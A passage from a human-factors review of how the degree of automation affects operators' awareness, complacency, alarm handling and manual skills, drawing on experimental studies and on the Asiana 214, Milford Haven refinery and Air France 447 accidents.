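There is little evidence for that figure, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. One of them, by Manzey and colleagues, simulated the life-support system in a space capsule. Fifty-six engineering students had to find faults such as leaking valves and control the affected part by hand during repairs. Some students had no aid, while others had one that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the actions to take, or one that carried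 out those actions once the student agreed.

All the aids helped until they failed. After a failure, only students who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. The aid that recommended actions was already past the supposed boundary, but its users had no such trouble. In this experiment, as in Endsley and Kaber's, the harm began when people stopped carrying out the actions themselves.

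The boundary better fits failures in which the automation keeps working but gives wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) of pilots dealing with in-flight icing. One aid told the pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots with either aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when its information was accurate, and fewer when it was inaccurate. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. In a 2007 study of military command decisions, the worst decisions likewise followed a specific but wrong recommendation.

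How far automation can go before it becomes risky seems to depend on how it fails. If it stops working, the trouble comes mainly from operators no longer carrying out the actions themselves. If it gives wrong information, it is risky even when it only recommends actions. Leaving the choice of action to the operator does not remove that risk, because people in the Berlin experiment trusted wrong diagnoses too readily whichever aid they had.

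### A test with licensed operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that any of this applied to real control rooms. In their 2018 critique, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they noted that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Across the four, they found almost no consistent relation between automation and workload, awareness or performance.

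This understates the evidence from professionals in one respect. The icing study was one of the four, but the table, which takes its figures from the meta-analysis, lists only a routine benefit for it. The meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns as failures, so it left out the pilots' poor decisions after wrong advice.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own test of eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test and operate pressure-relief valves, in conditions ranging from fully manual to mostly automatic. In every scenario, a relief valve stuck open and the automatic procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to close a second valve on the same line. Another fault, such as a leak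 or a pump trip, then disturbed the plant, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both the fault and the shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again.

More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall.

By contrast, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the automation as it did more, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it are worse at detecting problems, diagnosing them and recovering from them. Both effects were statistically clear, and the drop in cooperation was the largest effect in the experiment.

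The slides also describe an earlier experiment with automated procedures in a French simulator. Automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning list the experiment as evidence from licensed operators, but elsewhere they say that most participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so it is weak evidence about crews.

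### The replies

Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors disputed the nuclear study in their 2020 paper *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew manage a broken valve, however automated the aid is. They also argued that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with failure performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' ratings.

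The researchers measured awareness by having operators rate, after each scenario, how important various readings had been, and comparing these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection was that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios to address the complaint about numbers, and again found no effect on response time or task performance.

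Endsley joined the debate in 2024. She accepted the stuck valve as a realistic failure, since automation often stops because of a fault in the equipment it depends on, but she agreed with the other objections. She added that the crews would have expected trouble after the first scenario, and that ratings collected at the end may show only what operators had worked out by then. She also thought that following a checklist with no competing task was unlikely to put anyone out of the loop. She argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that don't find it cannot refute it, and she cited aircraft accidents as evidence that it occurs outside laboratories.

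Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the crews did have competing problems. They added that the repeated fault had not become easy, since some crews never found the solution and others found it in one scenario but were slow to apply it in the next. They argued that if a model predicts harm from automation in general, that harm should appear in realistic work, and that the model's supporters cannot defend it by listing conditions it leaves out.

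If automation's effect on operators depends on competing tasks, displays, training and the kind of failure, a designer cannot predict it from the degree of automation alone. The nuclear study cannot show that highly automated procedures are safe when the procedure system gives a wrong instruction, because the system never gave one during the study. Its measure of awareness is also too unusual to support the claim that automation improved awareness. The accidents show that automation can leave professionals unable to respond, but they do not show whether those professionals would have done better with less automation.

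The missing experiment would expose licensed crews to a single unexpected failure of the automation itself, after a long period of reliable work, and measure what they knew at that moment. Most studies include several failures in one session, and people get better at detecting them after the first. Driving experiments have a similar gap. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed them in 2024 and found that many tested similar kinds of takeover, but only two tested what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor feeding bad data to automation that otherwise works as designed.

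### Rail signalling

In one railway study, high automation did well even when things went wrong. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2014), in *Impact of automation*, compared three levels of signalling automation. At the lowest, signallers were responsible for moving every train. At the middle level, the system sent trains along predefined paths. At the highest, software used the timetable to set the trains' routes.

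Signallers reported less workload with each increase in automation, in both normal running and disruption. Their performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level, which matters because every signaller must reach a standard. But Balfe and colleagues found that the middle level gave much of the benefit, perhaps with lower cost and complexity.

A disrupted timetable is a harder test than an ordinary day, but it differs from a failure of the signalling software. The study therefore supports using high automation to keep traffic moving, but does not show how signallers would cope without it.

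### Why a single scale misleads

Some practitioners have stopped using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines first defined a simple hierarchy of automation for their pilots. The airlines dropped it after using it in training and operations, because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that no single hierarchy covers. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

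Jamieson and Skraaning had run into the same problem in their own data. In a 1998 experiment, experts classified six nuclear scenarios by level of automation. The researchers later tried to confirm the classification by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

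Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had the more basic objection that on the ten-level scale, the computer can gain control only if the person loses it. In 2020 he proposed two separate axes, one for human control and one for computer automation, and argued that good designs can score high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and the moment and can change the settings. A hospital pain-relief pump lets the patient request a dose by pressing a button, within limits that prevent an overdose. An airbag is highly automated but leaves the person no control, which is appropriate because nobody could react in time.

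Shneiderman's framework, which puts automation and human control on separate axes, corrects the mistaken belief that more automation always means less control. That belief could lead a designer to reject a tool that would give the operator more control. But the axes have no units, so two people could place the same system in different positions and have no way to settle who is right. "Human control" might also mean either the options an operator formally has or the control the operator can actually exercise. Shneiderman's examples illustrate the framework but don't test whether people recover better from failures in systems that score high on both axes.

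The framework can also hide a trade-off within a single function. The camera scores high on both axes because the photographer and the software control different things. If both tried to set the exposure for the same picture, only one setting could be used. Likewise, a relief valve either waits for the operator's approval or opens without it. A veto reduces the conflict only if the operator has time to use it.

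### Making the choice

Choosing a level of automation separately for each function and stage is better than choosing one for the whole system. The evidence favours automating the gathering and analysis of information first, and leaving the operator to choose and carry out actions. The operator should still be able to see the readings behind a diagnosis, because people accept wrong diagnoses from automation.

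Automating the choice of action needs a stronger reason. The operator may have no time to decide, as with a trip that must act within seconds, or mistakes may do little harm and be easy to reverse. If neither applies, the operator should keep making the choice, even if the computer suggests options. If the automation also carries out the action and could stop without warning, the designer has to plan for an operator who has lost practice.

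How far to automate also depends on how often the automation fails. In a hypothetical comparison, a design in which the operator chooses the actions succeeds in 95 percent of routine cases and 85 percent of cases in which the automation fails. A more automated design succeeds in 99 percent of routine cases but only 50 percent of failure cases. The more automated design produces fewer errors overall if the automation fails in less than about 10 percent of cases. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the more automated design does less harm overall only if the automation fails in less than about 1.1 percent of cases.

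The meta-analysis cannot provide such figures for a real plant because it ranked results without measuring how much they differed. A designer has to get them from trials in which the plant's own operators use automation that sometimes stops and sometimes gives a plausible but wrong answer.

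## Keeping the operator aware of what the automation is doing

Operators must notice that automation has failed and work out what it has stopped doing before they can deal with the failure. Endsley, in slides from her company SA Technologies, divides situation awareness into three levels. For a pilot about to land, level 1 is seeing that the airspeed is 130 knots. Level 2 is understanding that this is too slow and that nothing is correcting it. Level 3 is foreseeing that the aircraft will come down short of the runway. A pilot can read every instrument correctly and still fail at level 2 or 3.

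### Watching instead of doing

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how awareness changes when a computer makes the decisions. Participants chose routes for car journeys, either on their own or with an expert system, a program that works out a recommendation. The system either advised them, acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or decided alone. The expert system then failed, and the participants who had used it had to choose unaided.

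People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Full automation reduced awareness more than intermediate levels of automation did. The loss was in level 2 awareness. People who had used the automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that these people had taken in information passively instead of working through it. If so, telling operators to look harder will not help much. The measured harm was a delay, though, and its importance depends on how much time the operator has.

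*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether controlling a system makes its failures easier to notice. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, with the autopilot handling all, some or none of the steering. The pilots noticed failures sooner in whatever the autopilot was controlling, and missed failures only in what they were flying by hand. A year later, Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in a task that involved following a moving target with a joystick. Participants detected changes in the system faster and more accurately when steering than when watching.

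William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right. Controlling a system helps people notice a failure if the work gives them clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Otherwise it is just extra work. This fits the difference between the tasks, since landing an aircraft by hand is far more demanding than following a target. It also means that giving an operator something to do helps only if the task reveals the state of the system.

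### Complacency and automation bias

As Bainbridge warned, operators also pay less attention to equipment they have come to trust. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that this affects performance. Forty people working on a simulated flight display kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

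*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of the method with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to respond. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 malfunctions caught in 16 or 9 in 16. For the other group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

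The group whose computer varied in reliability was soon detecting more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the computer missed. The group whose computer had constant reliability did much worse. When the computer stopped detecting any malfunctions in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

In the 1993 experiments, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Complacency in this sense therefore comes less from laziness than from how busy people divide their attention. The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

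Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to the word "complacency" because it is sensible to look less often at reliable equipment, and even an ideal monitor will occasionally miss a failure. The experiment partly answers this objection. An ideal monitor would check more often on a computer that misses seven malfunctions in 16 than on one that misses two, yet people with the worse computer did no better at catching its misses. But both computers failed far more often than any airline or refinery would tolerate, so the detection rates don't apply to real control rooms.

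Training offers limited protection against missing faults. In a similar experiment that Gawron summarises, people detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves and under 40 percent when a computer did the monitoring. Even pilots detected less than 60 percent with the computer monitoring.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to assume that all is well because it has raised no alarm, without checking the other evidence. The pilots who accepted wrong advice about icing showed this bias. One way to counter it is to make operators handle the evidence. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing faults on a ship. Both aids gave the same advice, but one required the student to enter readings from the affected equipment, while the other did the whole diagnosis by itself. Students with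 the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions, and they were less methodical once they had to work without it.

### Faults that give little sign

How soon an operator notices a failure depends heavily on what it looks like. In simulator trials in 1968, Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail during the final approach. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted off by a quarter of a degree per second, and 39 of 216 in which it stopped making corrections. Without a caution light, they took an average of 16 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped, compared with 7 seconds for the drift. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

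Slow failures can take minutes to notice. Beringer and Harris found in 1997 that 24 pilots responded within 5 seconds when a fault rolled the aircraft rapidly, but took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes when the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude slowly drifted. Automation lengthens the delay when it compensates for a fault, as the autopilot did on Flight 006. Designers should therefore include the time needed to notice such failures when they estimate how long an operator needs to respond.

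### Modes that change without a command

A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and responds to commands. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but wrong in the current one. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that automation had made these errors harder to avoid. A simple device changes mode only when somebody switches it, so its user only has to remember the last setting. A modern autopilot also changes mode when it reaches a selected altitude or comes close to a speed limit, or as a side effect of some other input. A pilot therefore has to keep track of what the automation is doing, even when nobody has given it a command.

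### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777, and the captain monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct path was out of service. Lacagnina (2014) describes the approach in *Mismanaged Descent*, based on the NTSB's findings.

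Air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the runway. The crew did not descend steeply enough, and at about that distance they were 450 feet too high. The pilot set 3,000 feet in the altitude selector, ready for a climb if he had to abandon the landing. Less than a minute later he wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change speed. This mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was now above it, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power.

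The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves them where they are. HOLD makes sense while the autopilot is on, because in flight level change mode the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, no automatic system was controlling the speed.

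The pilot thought the autothrottle would resume holding the selected speed. He also counted on a feature that engages the autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow. In *Lasting Impact*, which reports a talk by two NTSB investigators, Rosenkrans (2015) writes that this feature did not work in HOLD mode.

| Height | Airspeed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 feet | 165 knots | The pilot selected a target speed of 137 knots |
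| 500 feet | 137 knots | Speed was on target, but the engines were idling and the descent was too fast |
| 219 feet | about 130 knots | All the approach lights beside the runway showed red, meaning far too low |
| Below 100 feet | 114 knots | The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward |
| 39 feet | 103 knots | The control column shook to warn of a stall |

William Bramble, one of the investigators, said that the instructor did not notice the low speed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying did not notice it for at least 24. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the crew became aware at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too low and too slow. They did not start to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for that decision. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers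 died.

The cockpit display had marked the change to HOLD for ten seconds. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides show that the pilot selected flight level change just before the instructor set the flaps, and did not call out the selection. The crew had little else to alert them. At 500 feet the airspeed was correct but falling fast. Losing speed normally makes the control column feel heavier, but the pilot had not trimmed the aircraft and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so he could easily have missed a few more pounds.

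The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the crash to the crew's handling and monitoring, and lists the complexity of the automation and inadequate explanations in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. The automation's logic was hard to follow. For example, each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. The autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both switches had been off at the same moment, but the instructor turned one back on too soon.

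Better training might have prevented the accident, but one instructor said he had warned this pilot's class about the exception in HOLD. The pilot flew very few approaches of this kind, and a classroom warning is easy to forget under pressure. The board wanted a simpler design as well as better training.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

The 777 crew missed one small signal, but the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had far too many. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire there, and the staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the next five hours. One vessel's outlet valve had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing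 flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which leads to the stack that burns off waste gas.

An outlet pipe on that line broke and released 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) lists 26 people injured and none killed. Few staff were on the site because it was a Sunday.

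The figure usually given for the last 11 minutes is 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can diagnose a fault when alarms arrive that fast, and acknowledging them takes time away from looking for it. The displays also had no overview of the process. Marsh says they should have included a mass balance, which compares what enters the plant with what leaves it. That could have shown liquid accumulating even though one valve's indicator was wrong.

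Alarms were only one of the causes. The pipe was corroded, and the company had replaced the system that emptied the flare drum with a slower one. Managers also kept the cracker running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of understanding the fault, but they might still have tried to keep the unit running.

In 1999, EEMUA, a British users' association for engineering equipment, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. ABB, a supplier of control systems, summarises the guide's targets. An operator should get less than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of a major upset. About 5 percent of alarms should have high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, an *alarm flood* typically begins when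 the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the limit for an upset.

To meet the targets, plants use *alarm rationalisation*. Staff review each alarm, remove those that require no action, and give the rest a priority and a documented response. The case for this is strong because operators learn to ignore alarms that rarely matter, as pilots did with false terrain warnings. HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That is only two or three alarms every ten minutes, so operators can start ignoring alarms at rates well below an alarm flood.

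The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, the published targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them, and those committees put the most an operator can manage at 12 alarms an hour, twice the steady-state target in EEMUA 191. A monthly average can also look acceptable even if operators were overloaded for an hour. Operators also learn how the plant is changing from some alarms that require no action. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that plants may have to cut their alarms to a tenth of the current number, and that they struggle to do this without reducing awareness. A plant that removes an alarm of this kind should keep the information visible on a display.

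### Better displays

Displaying the current mode is necessary but not enough. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed, altitude and heading much more than the mode display. They often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes they saw a new mode without realising what it meant for the aircraft. Calling out each change helps, but crews are most likely to forget to do it when they are busy. Signals that pilots don't have to look at are more promising. In a simulator experiment that Sarter published with Aaron Sklar in 1999, pilots noticed unexpected mode changes more often and sooner when a device vibrated against their wrist.

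A trend display shows both a value and where it is heading, which supports the third level of awareness. It would suit the slow failures that pilots took minutes to notice. But Flight 214 already had an arc on the map showing where the aircraft would reach the selected altitude, and another indicator showing its height relative to the planned path. Either could have shown the crew early on that they were too high. Trend displays help only operators who look at them, so a dangerous trend also needs an alert. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight. The NTSB suggested that an alert for landing might have to account for height and for the time engines take to build up power.

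*Transparency* goes further by displaying the automation's current goal, the reasons for its actions and the predicted outcome. The evidence is moderately encouraging. Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments in 2022 and found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance. It did not add to workload when people were supervising automation or responding to its proposals. Results varied with the task and with how well the designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

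Explanations can also make automation bias worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Operators therefore still need a way to check the recommendations, which is harder with AI agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that these agents weaken the operator's understanding because they are opaque, they adapt, and they delegate work to one another.

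### Signs that awareness is slipping

Surprise is the clearest sign that an operator has lost track of what the automation is doing. When the 777 began to climb, the pilot stopped the climb without working out why it had happened, so he did not learn what else had changed. If there is time, an operator who cancels an unexpected action should find out what mode the automation is in before doing anything else.

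A normal reading can also mislead when the inputs behind it are abnormal. The 777 was at exactly the right speed at 500 feet, but with its engines idling it could not stay there. Flight 006 was still flying almost straight when its control wheel had moved well to the left. Operators should therefore look at how much the automation is doing to keep a value steady. They also have reason to doubt the display when two indications conflict, such as when an outlet valve reads open but the vessel keeps filling.

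Other signs appear in people's behavior. Operators silence alarms without acting on them, crews stop calling out mode changes, or two people turn out to have different ideas about who is responsible for what. A supervisor can check an operator's awareness during an ordinary shift by asking what the automation is controlling, what it will do next and what would make it stop. Formal tests use similar questions. On Flight 214, the pilot would probably have answered, wrongly, that the autothrottle was holding 137 knots.

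## Keeping the operator able to take over

An operator who has noticed a failure may still be unable to take over from the automation. In an aircraft, taking over requires hand skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls smoothly. It also requires thinking skills, such as keeping track of position, remembering what comes next and working out which instrument is wrong. And it takes time, because someone who has been watching, reading or sleeping first has to work out what is happening. Practice that keeps up a pilot's hand skills may do little to maintain their thinking skills or reduce the time they need to take over.

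### What pilots forget

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. They had kept most of their hand skills, but their mental arithmetic, memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but leave much of the work to the automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, removing different aids in turn. A second pilot carried out any tasks the tested pilot delegated but gave no advice.

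The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach by hand, sometimes also without the flight director. Casner and colleagues counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale. The amount of automation did not significantly affect the number of errors during the arrival and the approach, but speed control was worse in one of the manual conditions during the missed approach. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

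The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, and only one made no significant errors. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment. But four read a descent off the chart and then did not fly it, seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, and six then flew the wrong heading. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

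Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

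Pilots usually noticed that something was wrong but often followed the faulty instrument anyway. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots whose airline training had included confusing indications did no better, possibly because airlines practise the same few failures.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their thinking skills. That is plausible, but with 16 people it is hard to tell whether years of inattention had eroded the skill or inattentive pilots did worse that day. The experiment found weaknesses, but nobody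 had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

### Recent practice and total experience

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand, without a flight director. They compared captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor of accuracy than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

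An earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous month the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. Seven captains and two first officers deviated more than a licensing test allows. The groups also differed in age, rank and aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap. The 2016 study is stronger on this point because it included both ranks in each fleet.

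Casner and colleagues concluded that hand skills were largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they erode. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured skill. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a course needle at the end of its scale, which is about twice the licensing limit of one dot. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the size of deviations throughout the approach. Casner's 747 pilots were also volunteers, and skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. For that reason, Haslbeck and colleagues had the airline assign pilots to their experiment.

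The findings are compatible if pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but can usually still keep the aircraft roughly where it should be. Twenty of the 27 captains stayed within the limits. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports less reassuring results. Its 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline transport licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, those pilots also overrated their skills, so an airline cannot rely on pilots to ask for practice when they need it.

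### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed.

Shortly after 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. One displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 60, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The flight controls also changed to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift.)

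The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected by moving the stick from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said that they had lost the airspeed readings. The colleague then noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

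At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The false speed readings had lasted about a minute at most.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was now falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The measured speed had dropped below 60 knots, at which point the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

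The recording ended at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

### Lost skill or missing training

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as a sign of inadequate manual flying skill. The pilot handled the aircraft poorly, but that does not show that he had lost a skill he once had. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised approaching a stall at low altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much wider, and in those exercises they knew the stall warning was coming.

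The co-pilots recognised that the speed readings were wrong but never called for the procedure that deals with this, and they never identified the stall. Crews in earlier incidents with unreliable speeds had made similar mistakes, doubting the stall warning and repeatedly not applying the procedure.

The cockpit gave the crew little help. No message showed that the speed measurements disagreed, and the flight director's bars disappeared and came back, at times suggesting that the nose should go up. The warning that stopped when the pilots did the wrong thing would have confused a well-practised crew too, though by then it was probably too late to recover.

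The accident is therefore good evidence that automation can suddenly hand back a task for which nobody has prepared the crew, but weak evidence that years of automated flying had eroded their skills. Not all pilots of automated aircraft react as this crew did. When Casner's pilots got their first stall warning with false airspeeds, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, although only five added thrust. However, they were in a simulator, and the 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, which is harder to dismiss than a voice warning.

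A pilot can meet a rule on recent practice without practising the skill that matters. Before this trip, the co-pilot who was not flying had not landed an A330 since 9 March. He flew the outward leg to Rio to get the recent experience he needed to keep his rating, but that leg gave him no practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated driving. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Averages from different experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. When they had been reading, the median rose to about 6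 seconds.

Five seconds' warning would have been enough for the median driver in the first condition, but 20 seconds too short for the slowest. Designers should therefore base the warning time on the slowest drivers. Even that may be too short, because these figures measure when drivers take the controls, which can be well before they understand the situation.

They also leave out anyone who never reacts. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. Drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car, but they often didn't react when the automation failed at very low speed. In one scenario, the car slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, the automation switched itself off, and the car rolled through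 the light unless the driver braked. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the automation failed just before a curve while drivers were busy with a display, and every driver left the road.

Drivers' readiness to take over depends heavily on what they do while the automation is driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled experiments in which drivers worked through tasks on a display. With both steering and speed automated, they completed 2.6 times as many tasks as when driving by hand. They could be more aware of the road than manual drivers if they had a reason to watch it, but were less aware if they were doing something else.

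In a more complex system, an operator can need minutes to work out what the system is doing. The plant operators Bainbridge described spent 15 to 30 minutes doing this before a shift. The captain of Air France Flight 447 was in the cockpit for nearly three minutes before impact and did not identify the stall.

### Practice in flight and in simulators

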